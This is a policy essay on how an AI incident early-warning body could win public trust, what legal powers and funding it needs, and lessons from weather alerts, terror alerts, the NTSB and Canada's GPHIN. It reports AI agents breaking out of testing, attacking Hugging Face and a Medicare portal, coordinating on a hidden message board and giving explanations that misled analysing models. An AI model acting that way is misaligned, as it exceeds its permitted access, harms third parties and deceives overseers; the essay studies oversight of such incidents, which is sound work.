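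Stating the relative risk as well might help. In one estimate that LeClerc cites, smokers have only about a 1.25% chance of lung cancer, but that is nearly six times the chance for non-smokers. But relative figures can make people overcautious. A warning to the banks could therefore give the probability, compare it with the probability in an ordinary week, and add that disconnecting is worthwhile if it costs less than 3% of the loss it would prevent.

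### Why the studies disagree

Lim and colleagues list the road-salting experiment among the studies that found no false-alarm effect. LeClerc and Joslyn, who ran it, called it the first evidence they knew of for a significant "cry wolf" effect in a controlled experiment on weather decisions, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Both descriptions are defensible, because students did worse when false alarms rose from 64% to 68% but did not do significantly better when they fell from 64% to 60%.

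The field studies are harder to reconcile, because people have little idea how many false alarms they get. In the survey by Lim and colleagues, the average false-alarm ratio was over 87%, but residents guessed 39%. Trainor and colleagues, after accounting for other factors, also found that the true ratio did not predict what people believed it to be. If false alarms do change behaviour, it can't be because everybody counts them accurately. Perhaps local broadcasters and officials become less insistent, and residents follow their lead. Places with many false alarms may also differ in ways the researchers did not measure.

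People also mean different things by a false alarm, so two neighbours who heard the same sirens could give a researcher opposite answers about whether they were false alarms. In the survey by Trainor and colleagues, 41% described a reasonable prediction that did not come true, 35% described a warning issued without good cause, and about 7% described siren tests and malfunctions.

The evidence also covers a narrow range. About 30% of the people Lim and colleagues surveyed lived in counties where every tornado warning had been a false alarm, so the survey is weak evidence of how people respond to warnings that usually come true.

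On balance, false alarms probably make people somewhat less willing to act on warnings, but less so than many forecasters fear. An AI body should be cautious about relying on this. Sheltering from a tornado means half an hour in a basement, and people can often see the storm that prompted the siren. Taking a website offline for a month is far more disruptive, and if no agent attacks, its users see no sign of the threat that prompted the shutdown.

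### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text that gave a figure, such as 1,484,000 people out of work in Britain. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and the rest read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

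| Version | Trust in the number (1 to 7) | Trust in the writers (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number with a vague statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no significant difference to trust in the number or in the writers. The vague statement lowered both, although the drop in trust in the writers did not recur in the second experiment. Trust in the number is close to a belief in competence, while trust in the writers also includes a belief in honesty. Participants in these experiments did not have to act on what they read.

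Warnings are about the future, unlike unemployment figures. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested both current figures and forecasts in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. In spring 2020 they told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding the range, 10% to 34%, slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source. A second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, found a similarly small effect for forecasts of deaths. Vague statements of uncertainty could again lower trust in both the number and the source. However, Kerr and colleagues cite another COVID-19 study in which a range of predicted deaths reduced trust in scientists.

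Small average effects may also hide opposite reactions. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* (2024) notes that admitting uncertainty can make a source seem more honest but, at least to some people, less competent. It cites a study in which 66% of participants thought a source was more honest because it discussed the uncertainty in its numbers.

*Public perceptions of biospecimen sampling and uncertainty* (2025) reviews research suggesting that people are more likely to mistrust a claim of absolute safety than an admission of uncertainty. But where trust is already low, they may take the admission as an attempt to avoid responsibility. The AI Security Institute's letter to the prime minister, in which it called itself "highly uncertain", gave no numbers, much like the vague statements in these experiments. The institute would probably have lost less trust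 and given him more information with a range such as "between 5% and 15%".

### The colour-coded terrorism alert

In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the US government introduced a terrorism alert with five colours, from green for low risk to red for severe. The national level moved between yellow and orange and never fell to the two lowest levels, green and blue. The government used red only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after police there uncovered a plot to blow up airliners.

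Most people could do nothing with this information, because an orange alert for the whole country did not specify what might happen, where, or what to do about it. Like the forecaster who always answers "20%", an alert that is almost always yellow can't separate dangerous months from quiet ones.

Many Americans also doubted that the alerts were honest. On 1 August 2004, three days after the Democratic convention, the government raised the alert level for financial buildings in New York, Newark and Washington. Much of the intelligence soon turned out to be years old. The sociologist Robb Willer found in *The Effects of Government-Issued Terror Warnings on Presidential Approval Ratings* (2004) that President Bush's approval rating rose by nearly three points, on average, after a warning. Tom Ridge, who ran the Department of Homeland Security at the time, wrote in 2009 that senior colleagues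 had pressed him to raise the level just before the 2004 election. He had resisted, and wondered afterwards whether the pressure was political.

A review in 2009 found that the public had little confidence in the system, and the department replaced it in April 2011 with the National Terrorism Advisory System. The new system had only two levels, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for one that was also specific and close. Each alert was to describe the threat as far as possible, suggest precautions, and expire on a stated date.

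This fixed the obvious faults but set the threshold so high that the department had not issued any alerts by December 2015. It then added a "bulletin" for general threats below that threshold. A system that never issues an alert avoids false alarms, but it gives people no way to judge whether it works. An AI body can avoid both mistakes by publishing its probabilities in quiet months and saving the word "warning" for when they rise.

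### Public and restricted warnings

In December 1988 an anonymous caller told the US embassy in Helsinki that someone would bomb a Pan Am flight from Frankfurt to the United States within two weeks. The embassy in Moscow posted the warning for its staff, but the public did not hear of it. On 21 December a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie and killed 270 people. Investigators judged the call to be a hoax and the timing a coincidence. Many bereaved families were still furious that the warning had given diplomats a chance to change their flights. The State Department now follows a "no double standard" rule, under which it generally shares with other Americans any threat it has shared with its own staff.

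Restricted warnings about AI could cause the same resentment. If a body told only ministries and large banks about a likely attack, a small hospital running the same software would remain exposed. Outsiders also can't check the accuracy of a warning they never see, so they have to take the body's word for it.

The main argument for secrecy is that details can help attackers. Services Australia had good reason not to announce the weakness in its Medicare portal while the portal was online. That reason was much weaker once the agency had taken the portal down, yet the public did not learn of the weakness for about another nine days. Details can also expose the person who reported the danger.

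Enrico Quarantelli and other sociologists who study disasters have found that panic, another common worry among officials, is rare and that most people behave sensibly. Bank runs are an exception, because it can be sensible to withdraw your money if everyone else is withdrawing theirs. In September 2007 the BBC correctly reported that the British bank Northern Rock had asked for emergency support, and customers withdrew roughly £1 billion the next day. A public warning that AI agents might attack payment systems could have a similar effect, so banks should probably hear it some hours before their customers do.

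*Early-warning Forecasting Center* goes further and proposes keeping forecasts private by default. The centre's forecasters might come across dangerous information, and a private forecast can always be published later, but publication can't be undone. Zhang also wants "altruistic actors", mainly people and funders in the effective altruism movement, to keep a knowledge advantage over everyone else. The centre could still release its less sensitive forecasts.

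Keeping forecasts private to avoid spreading dangerous information is reasonable, but doing so to keep an advantage is a poor basis for public trust. Zhang mentions a common criticism that people in the movement saw COVID-19 coming but mostly failed to bet against the relevant shares or do much to help. If a warning body's friends had made those bets, the public would reasonably have asked whom the forecasts were meant to benefit. Private forecasts are better suited to a charity deciding where to send its own staff than to a body that asks other people to close their websites.

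A middle course is to give different readers different amounts of detail. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes an American hub for AI incident reports that would work this way. The government would see the most detail and the public less. People who file reports could reveal their names only to the hub's staff. Those who agreed to share a redacted version of their report with other contributors could get earlier or fuller access to the data in return.

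Publishing restricted warnings after a delay helps the public check them. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. When an AI body sends a restricted warning, it could likewise announce that day that it has done so, lodge a digital fingerprint of the text, and publish the text within 90 days. Any extension should need approval from someone outside the body, because otherwise the most embarrassing warnings would tend to stay secret the longest.

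But delay does not help the small hospital in the meantime. The body can often tell organisations like this what to do without telling them why, for example by advising everyone with a certain kind of portal to take it offline this weekend. They would have to trust the advice, and would be more likely to if the body had published the reasons for its previous warnings on time.

### Whom people believe about AI

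Neither companies nor governments start with much public trust on AI. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reported that 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. More than half of the AI experts surveyed shared each of these doubts. Universities are trusted more. In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a survey of 17 countries by the University of Queensland and KPMG, about three-quarters or more of respondents were confident in universities and research institutions to develop and govern AI in the public interest.

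Those surveys asked who should build or govern AI, which is a slightly different question from whose warnings people would act on. They also predate the breakouts of 2026, which could have changed the answers in either direction. They still give a new body a reason to choose a university researcher as its public spokesperson ahead of a minister or a company executive.

Warnings from AI companies are unusual because they can also advertise the product. When a carmaker admits that its brakes may fail, people tend to believe it because the admission costs the company money. An AI company that calls its new model dangerously capable is also telling customers that the model is very capable. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. Some researchers dismissed this as a publicity stunt, and OpenAI released the full model that November,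 having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The caution may have been reasonable, but people who remember it have some reason to doubt similar announcements.

A company's warning is more credible when issuing it could hurt the company. OpenAI's admission that its agents had attacked Hugging Face led to a European investigation, so it is hard to read as advertising. A company risks much less by saying that next year's model may be too powerful to release. An early-warning body should therefore avoid repeating a developer's general claims about danger, and should say which evidence it has checked itself.

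Party loyalty also affects who listens to warnings. A Pew survey from 2025, when a Republican was president, found that 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. IBTimes UK has since reported that President Trump called AI safety a "hoax". If a government office issues a warning, many people may dismiss it because they oppose the president of the day. A body could reduce this problem by having forecasters split about equally between left and right, as Sentinel's are, provided that it tells people about the split.

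### What a body can do about it

The best-supported practice is to give a probability or a range together with advice. Experiments suggest that this improves both people's trust in warnings and how they act on them, although the evidence on action comes mainly from experiments with students and play money.

Some evidence supports giving *plain reasons* for a warning. *Communicating Risk in the Age of Misinformation* describes a study in which simplified, AI-written summaries of scientific work seemed more credible and were easier to understand, but sometimes made the scientists seem less expert. A body can reduce this effect on perceived expertise by adding half a page of plain explanation to the front of the technical report instead of replacing it.

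The evidence for a *published record* is indirect. A 2015 study by Joseph Ripberger and colleagues, reviewed by Lim and colleagues, found that false alarms and missed tornadoes both lowered trust in the Weather Service, so accuracy matters. But most residents don't know their local false-alarm ratio, and few will read a calibration table. The record is mainly for journalists, security managers and critics, whose opinion of the body reaches everyone else.

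Less evidence supports *prompt correction*. Trainor and colleagues point out that the US National Weather Service has no routine way of telling people that a tornado warning was a false alarm, or why. LeClerc cites research in which car drivers tolerated false alarms better when they could recognise the cause. When a warning expires, an AI body could send everyone who received it a short message explaining what the forecasters saw and what they now think happened. If the body has published a wrong number, it should correct it the same day through the same channels.

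The case for a consistent voice rests mostly on disasters such as L'Aquila, where the public heard an official's reassurance instead of the scientists' more careful view. One named person should speak for the body during an incident. That person must still be free to announce that a forecast has risen from 5% to 20%, because hiding the change to look steady would damage trust more once people found out.

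*Disclosing interests* is necessary but can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had advisers help other people estimate the value of jars of coins. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Forecasters at an AI body should therefore sell any shares they hold in AI companies rather than just declare them. They can declare interests they can't get rid of, such as a former job at OpenAI, next to the forecasts those interests might affect.

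## What public and private bodies are empowered to do

Forecasters who have sold their shares in AI companies can still lose their jobs over an unwelcome warning, and they have little evidence to work from if developers refuse to share information. Both problems depend on the body's *mandate*, the duties and powers that a law, a contract or its own charter gives it. Among the public bodies that now deal with AI incidents, only the EU's AI Office has much legal power, and its main job is enforcement.

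### Five powers

A power to *demand information* would have let an early-warning body require OpenAI, in June 2026, to disclose everything it knew about the alert of 27 June. A power to *enter and test* would let the body examine the agents itself. A power to *publish without permission* would prevent companies and ministers from blocking a warning. A power to *compel a response* could range from requiring the recipient to reply with reasons by a deadline to making it withdraw a model. *Protection from dismissal* would keep the head and staff in their posts if they embarrassed powerful people.

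The table compares the main AI bodies in December 2026, with the American transport safety board at the bottom as a yardstick.

| Body | Demand information | Enter and test | Publish without permission | Compel a response | Protection from dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | no | no | no | no | none |
| CAISI (US) | no | by agreement | no | no | ordinary staff rules |
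| AI Security Institute (UK) | no | by agreement | no | no | ordinary staff rules |
| AI Office (EU) | yes | yes, but its reach over unreleased models is in dispute | no, the Commission decides | yes, up to withdrawing a model | ordinary staff rules |
| Planned regulator (Australia) | proposed | proposed, through a separate institute | undecided | proposed, with penalties | undecided |
| METR at OpenAI, summer 2026 | no | by consent, for six days | yes, after OpenAI's redactions | no | OpenAI could not dismiss its staff |
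| National Transportation Safety Board (US) | yes | yes | yes | a written reply from the transport department | in law, for board members |

### Washington's task force and testing centre

The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this started a 120-day period ending on 12 February 2027. By then the Force must report on AI's risks and opportunities to President Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, to whom it answers, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*. The Force has also commissioned the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models.

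Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force. One of its vice chairs, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, has the job closest to early warning. Michael's task is to build a reporting system that gives the government early notice of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). In November he told the Force about progress on national reporting standards, according to CNA.

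The Force can't make anyone use that system. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter proposes examining whether developers should be legally required to notify the government. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that the initiative has no durable strategy authorised by Congress. This matters for early warning because a president can dissolve a task force he created by announcement, or replace its leaders, at any time.

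Some of the Force's leaders do have legal powers in their other jobs. Andrew Ferguson, another vice chair, runs the Federal Trade Commission, which can demand documents from companies and sue them. The Justice Department has set up a separate task force to organise its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) notes that this group is also the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group. A developer thinking of telling Michael about a near miss would therefore want written confirmation of whether Ferguson or a prosecutor will read the same report. The liability relief that officials discussed in November might eventually settle that question.

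The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a part of NIST that tests models. In June 2025 the Commerce Department gave it that name and told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified tests for national-security risks. CAISI can learn a good deal from developers that cooperate, but it can't require them to hand over a model or a log, and a company may stop cooperating during an embarrassing incident. Its director answers, through NIST, to the Commerce Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet.

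### What Brussels can demand

The European Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It can use them in stages. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Office starts with a formal request for information, which sets a deadline and warns of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, the Office may evaluate the model. The Commission can then require a company to reduce the risk and, in an extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

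The Office sent its first requests, covering security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on the market, on 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that specific questions about the summer's incidents went to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. That date was 113 days after Hugging Face made the attack public. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said an approach about those incidents came in October.

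The questions were basic, such as how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen confirmed that the companies had filed incident reports. She said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, partly because the companies do not always know what their agents are doing. The Office had the strongest legal powers in the field, but they had not given it a complete list of incidents or advance notice of any.

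This was not yet a formal investigation, though people often call it one. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies, possibly not until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

OpenAI and Anthropic may also dispute whether the AI Act applies. Some lawyers think it covers only models on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said that the rules do not apply during the test phase, but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. That reading would cover the Hugging Face attack but not an agent that tried to get out and failed, so the Office's power to ask questions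 would begin at about the time it became too late for a warning. Another route, described by Bloomberg's sources, is to treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The AI Act contains one provision designed to give warning. A panel of independent scientists may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, and the Office may then use its powers to investigate. The panel, whose members include the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, already advises the Office on the 2026 incidents. But the Office does not have to act on an alert, and the hospital or bank at risk may never hear of it. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, which would make it less dependent on developers' descriptions of their models.

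### London depends on consent too

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department and has no statutory powers over developers. It tests models before release because the companies have agreed to let it.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to it. Later that month, news outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico, attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official explained the request by saying that "they're American companies". Neither company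 had confirmed the report when ITPro published its article.

In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls this a reversal of the American policy and credits Narayan's lobbying. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan said that anyone relying on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

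The institute lost access for a few weeks at a foreign government's request, and no one has reported that it did anything wrong. A British law would have helped only in part. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company could respond by releasing the model there later or not at all, and Parliament could not easily make an American company disobey the US government. A forecasting body in a country without large developers should assume that its access may stop without notice and keep sources that don't depend on that access, such as victims' security teams.

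### Canberra's plan

On 10 November, Australia published the findings of a review of the Medicare breach and announced that it would legislate for a new AI safety regulator. This would make Australia the second government in the table with enforcement powers. Frontier developers operating in Australia would have to keep security controls, allow independent evaluation of their models and notify the government of incidents "rapidly". The regulator would enforce these duties with significant penalties, while the existing AI Safety Institute, in the industry department, would do the testing, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

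The announcement came without a draft law. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists some of the missing details, including a starting date and the thresholds that decide which companies are covered. The law firm also notes that ministers had not mentioned "limited use" protection, a safe harbour for what a company discloses about an incident. Australia already offers this protection, with exceptions, to companies that voluntarily report an attack to its cyber security coordinator.

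The omission matters more because the review also recommended that agencies consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. Another recommendation was to explore protections for people who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. If the offence becomes law before the protections do, developers who see something odd in a test run will consult a criminal lawyer before they tell anyone else. The government has not published the full review, apparently for reasons of national security, so outsiders can't yet learn from it.

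### What a private mandate rests on

A private body's charter binds only the body itself. Sentinel, the small forecasting group described earlier, works from public material, so it can publish whatever it likes but never sees a developer's logs. METR gained access to OpenAI's logs by accepting OpenAI's terms.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, studying how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. They took no payment from OpenAI. Press accounts, such as The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, say the investigation covered only the week of the attack. The investigators' own report gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. noze's *The METR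 investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* explains the difference by noting that most of the work concerned 7 to 13 July.

| | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 26 June to 13 July | May and most of June |
| Events | the attack on Hugging Face and the agents' message board | earlier episodes during training, and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure |

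OpenAI could also redact the report. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can believe this statement because METR has a reputation to lose, but it covers only what the investigators saw.

Six days was also too short for three people to read the material, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the models doing the analysis were often "very credulous" about the rogue agents' explanations. A body with a right of entry could have stayed until people had read the most important transcripts.

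In October METR called for fuller investigations of such cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that investigators would establish what the agents did and which safeguards were on, then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fix addresses the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. It suggests narrower early inquiries to release basic facts sooner, and these would be more useful for warning.

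### The auditors promised in the White House Accord

The Accord that six companies signed on 29 September promises more permanent outside scrutiny. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company is to have four layers: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from the team and the auditor. The Accord is voluntary and one page long, and on legislation it states only that it may make sense "over time".

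On 3 December the White House and the companies added dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January as well. The White House's statement does not provide for the auditor to tell anyone outside the company about a danger. An auditor who found agents using a hidden message board would report it to the board committee. That may be quick and effective inside the company, but it would not help the next organisation in Hugging Face's position.

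OpenAI has gone further than the Accord's text by bringing in four research organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) under agreements dated 16 November. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the terms fall well short of this. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, and OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pledge remains unmet, but considers the four credible partners and thinks having them there at all is good news.

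Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how a contract can substitute for a power to publish. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions weaken its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

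Those terms are reasonable for a study, but they leave a gap for early warning. If an engineer casually mentioned that nobody had followed up the previous night's alert, Apollo could probably not warn an outside company until it had found the alert for itself. An early-warning body negotiating such a contract should ask for a clause that lets it tell a likely victim about an urgent danger within hours, without waiting for OpenAI's confirmation. It should also ask for a fixed term, so that the developer can't end the arrangement right after a warning.

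### Should a regulator also issue the warnings?

A regulator can back its warnings with penalties. If the AI Office told a developer that its test was likely to end in a break-in, the developer would know that a fine might follow. A body that can only advise has no such power, so developers may ignore its warnings.

In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Windsor, Ontario, and the crew managed to land. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order changes, recommended modifying the door's lock and adding vents to the cabin floor. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft, could have ordered the changes but accepted the manufacturer's assurances instead. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

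The National Transportation Safety Board was originally part of the Department of Transportation, as was the Federal Aviation Administration. Congress separated the board from the department in the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, which took effect in April 1975. Congress reasoned that the board's work would often lead it to criticise other agencies, and that no agency could do this properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from them. The Act required the Secretary of Transportation to answer each of the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days, but it did not give the board power to ground aircraft.

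A more recent accident shows why a regulator may be a poor source of warnings about its own field. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The board went through records that the FAA already held and found 15,214 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner had come close together near the airport. The FAA had the power to act on those records before the collision. In March, long before it finished its investigation, the board issued an urgent recommendation to close part of a helicopter route, and the transport secretary accepted it that day.

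The board can issue subpoenas and enter accident sites, so a company can't refuse to cooperate. Its rules also protect candour. Nobody can use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, and manufacturers may send engineers, but not lawyers, to help establish the facts. The engineers' evidence can still hurt their employer's reputation.

The main question is how much a regulator gains by using compulsion and how much candour it loses. To see how the two interact, suppose 60 near misses happen in a year.

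| Who issues the warnings | Near misses it hears about | Share of its warnings that recipients act on | Near misses that lead to action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate body that can only advise | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| Regulator, if companies are very afraid of it | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Regulator, if companies are less afraid | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| Separate body whose warnings the regulator must answer | 30 | 70% | 21 |

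The regulator does better than the adviser if it hears about at least 17 of the near misses. Nobody has measured these shares for AI. Virkkunen's complaint about learning of cases from the press suggests that a regulator can miss a lot. Fear of fines can't fully explain this, because some developers didn't know about the incidents either.

The bottom row is roughly the transport board's arrangement, and it seems the best model for AI. The early-warning body would have its own legal power to demand logs, and the safe harbour described earlier would keep the regulator from using them against the company. The regulator would receive the warning and have to reply. Ninety days is much too long for a reply about AI agents, and two working days would be more sensible when a test is still running.

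A reader commenting on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* made the same comparison, asking for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence" and for legislation to require both in severe cases if companies do not volunteer. GovAI's September brief also called for mandatory independent investigations.

Transport investigators can guard the wreckage after an accident, but an AI developer holds the evidence on its own servers, so an AI board would need the power to order companies to preserve it. The transport board also does most of its work after an accident, when the public demands answers. A body that tries to inspect a company before anything has gone wrong will have less support.

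A statute does not fully protect the people in charge either. The board's five members serve five-year terms, and the law lets a president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump nevertheless dismissed one of them, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and Brown sued. Such legal protection depends on the courts' willingness to enforce it, but it still makes dismissing an official slower and more public than reassigning one.

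### How Canada's alerts stopped

Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) shows that a body can stop issuing warnings without being abolished. Since the late 1990s, its software and analysts have searched the world's news for signs of epidemics, and in 2002 they picked up early reports of what turned out to be SARS. When something looked serious, the analysts sent an alert to subscribers in Canada and abroad, including the World Health Organization.

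Canada's Auditor General reported in 2021 that the network had issued 877 alerts in 2009, the year of the swine flu pandemic, 198 in 2013 and one in 2019. In late 2018 the Public Health Agency of Canada, which runs the network, began requiring senior managers to approve alerts. It also wanted the analysts to spend more time on domestic matters. After an alert on 24 May 2019, the network sent no more until August 2020, a gap that included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Alerts resumed after The Globe and Mail reported much of this in July 2020.

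The health minister ordered an independent review, chaired by Margaret Bloodworth, a former national security adviser. Her panel found that approval of alerts had moved up to senior management, and that the agency lacked clear written procedures for when to send an alert and who should decide. It called for the agency to write them. An extra approval step can stop alerts even if no manager wants to suppress them. Managers who don't follow outbreaks every day will hesitate over an uncertain report, and analysts who expect to wait a week for approval will soon stop asking for it.

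Canada's own officials probably learned about COVID-19 despite the missing alert, because the network noticed reports of pneumonia in Wuhan on the night of 30 December 2019 and included them in its daily report the next day. The missing alert mattered more to subscribers abroad, who relied on the alerts, but they could still turn to ProMED, a volunteer-based disease-reporting service that posted a notice about Wuhan on the night of 30 December. An AI body would often work from confidential logs, so if it failed to issue a warning, nobody else could issue one.

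The body's founding law should name the official who may send a warning and forbid requiring anyone else's approval unless the law is amended. Letting the director veto a warning in writing, as the earlier procedure does, is less dangerous than requiring the director's approval, because the warning goes out unless the director acts. The body should also publish each month how many warnings its analysts proposed and how many it sent. In Canada, monthly counts of zero from June 2019 would have prompted questions a year before a newspaper raised them.

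## Funding and the incentives it creates

A body with the right to demand logs and publish warnings still needs a funder to pay its analysts, and the funder may dislike what they find. Before accepting money, the body should know who can stop the payments, what the funder would prefer to hear, and whether issuing a warning will leave the body better or worse off.

| Source of money | Who can stop it | What the payer would prefer to hear | What a warning does to the body's income |
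|---|---|---|---|
| Annual public budget | ministers or legislators, every year | that the government has the danger under control | may raise it if the warning proves right; may cut it if the warning embarrasses the government |
| Multi-year grant | the funder, usually at renewal | that the grant was a good idea | little effect until the last year |
| Industry levy | legislators, whom companies can lobby | that products are safe and can go on sale soon | none directly, if the law fixes the rate |
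| Company membership fees | any member that leaves | useful news about attackers, and nothing in public about itself | may cost it the fee of the member concerned |
| Client fees | the client, when the contract ends | a clean result, on time | may lose that client, or attract others who want rigour |
| Donations | each donor | that the danger they worry about is real | alarming forecasts may raise more |
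| Insurance | the insurer, at renewal | which precautions reduce claims | helps, if the warning prevents insured losses |

Unlike most other funding, donations encourage alarm. Most people who give to an AI-risk organisation already believe the risk is serious, and an appeal describing a quiet quarter will probably raise less than one describing a crisis. Critics will point this out even if the body's forecasts are well calibrated, which is another reason to have outsiders score them.

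A levy protects a body from any single company, but the industry can still influence what the money buys. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of new medicines, and in return the agency has accepted deadlines. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, though FDA economists disputed the analysis. A levy for AI warnings should at least not come with a promise to clear models by a certain date.

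Membership fees work better when one member's accident hurts all the others. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and reports to their chief executives in confidence. Joseph Rees called his book about it *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), because another accident anywhere could have shut down the whole industry. AI developers have less reason to see each other's accidents this way, because a break-in at one company may send its customers to the others, even though it may also lead to regulation of them all.

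Insurers are a promising source of funding because they lose money when incidents lead to claims. American car insurers pay for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes cars and publishes the results. But insurers care about losses they have to cover, so they would have little interest in an agent that deceives its developer and does no damage.

*Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* suggests a different use of insurance, in which an organisation like Sentinel would buy cover against catastrophe. A $50,000 premium, for example, might pay out $1 million after a catastrophe, when the organisation would most need to hire people. Sempere's essay also suggests donations triggered by a forecast. In both cases, it matters who gets the money. A warning body that is paid after a disaster profits from its own missed warning. If a donation depends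 on a forecast reaching 5%, the forecasters who would receive it have a reason to raise their estimate from 4% to 5%. It would be safer to pay the money to emergency responders and use somebody else's forecast as the trigger.

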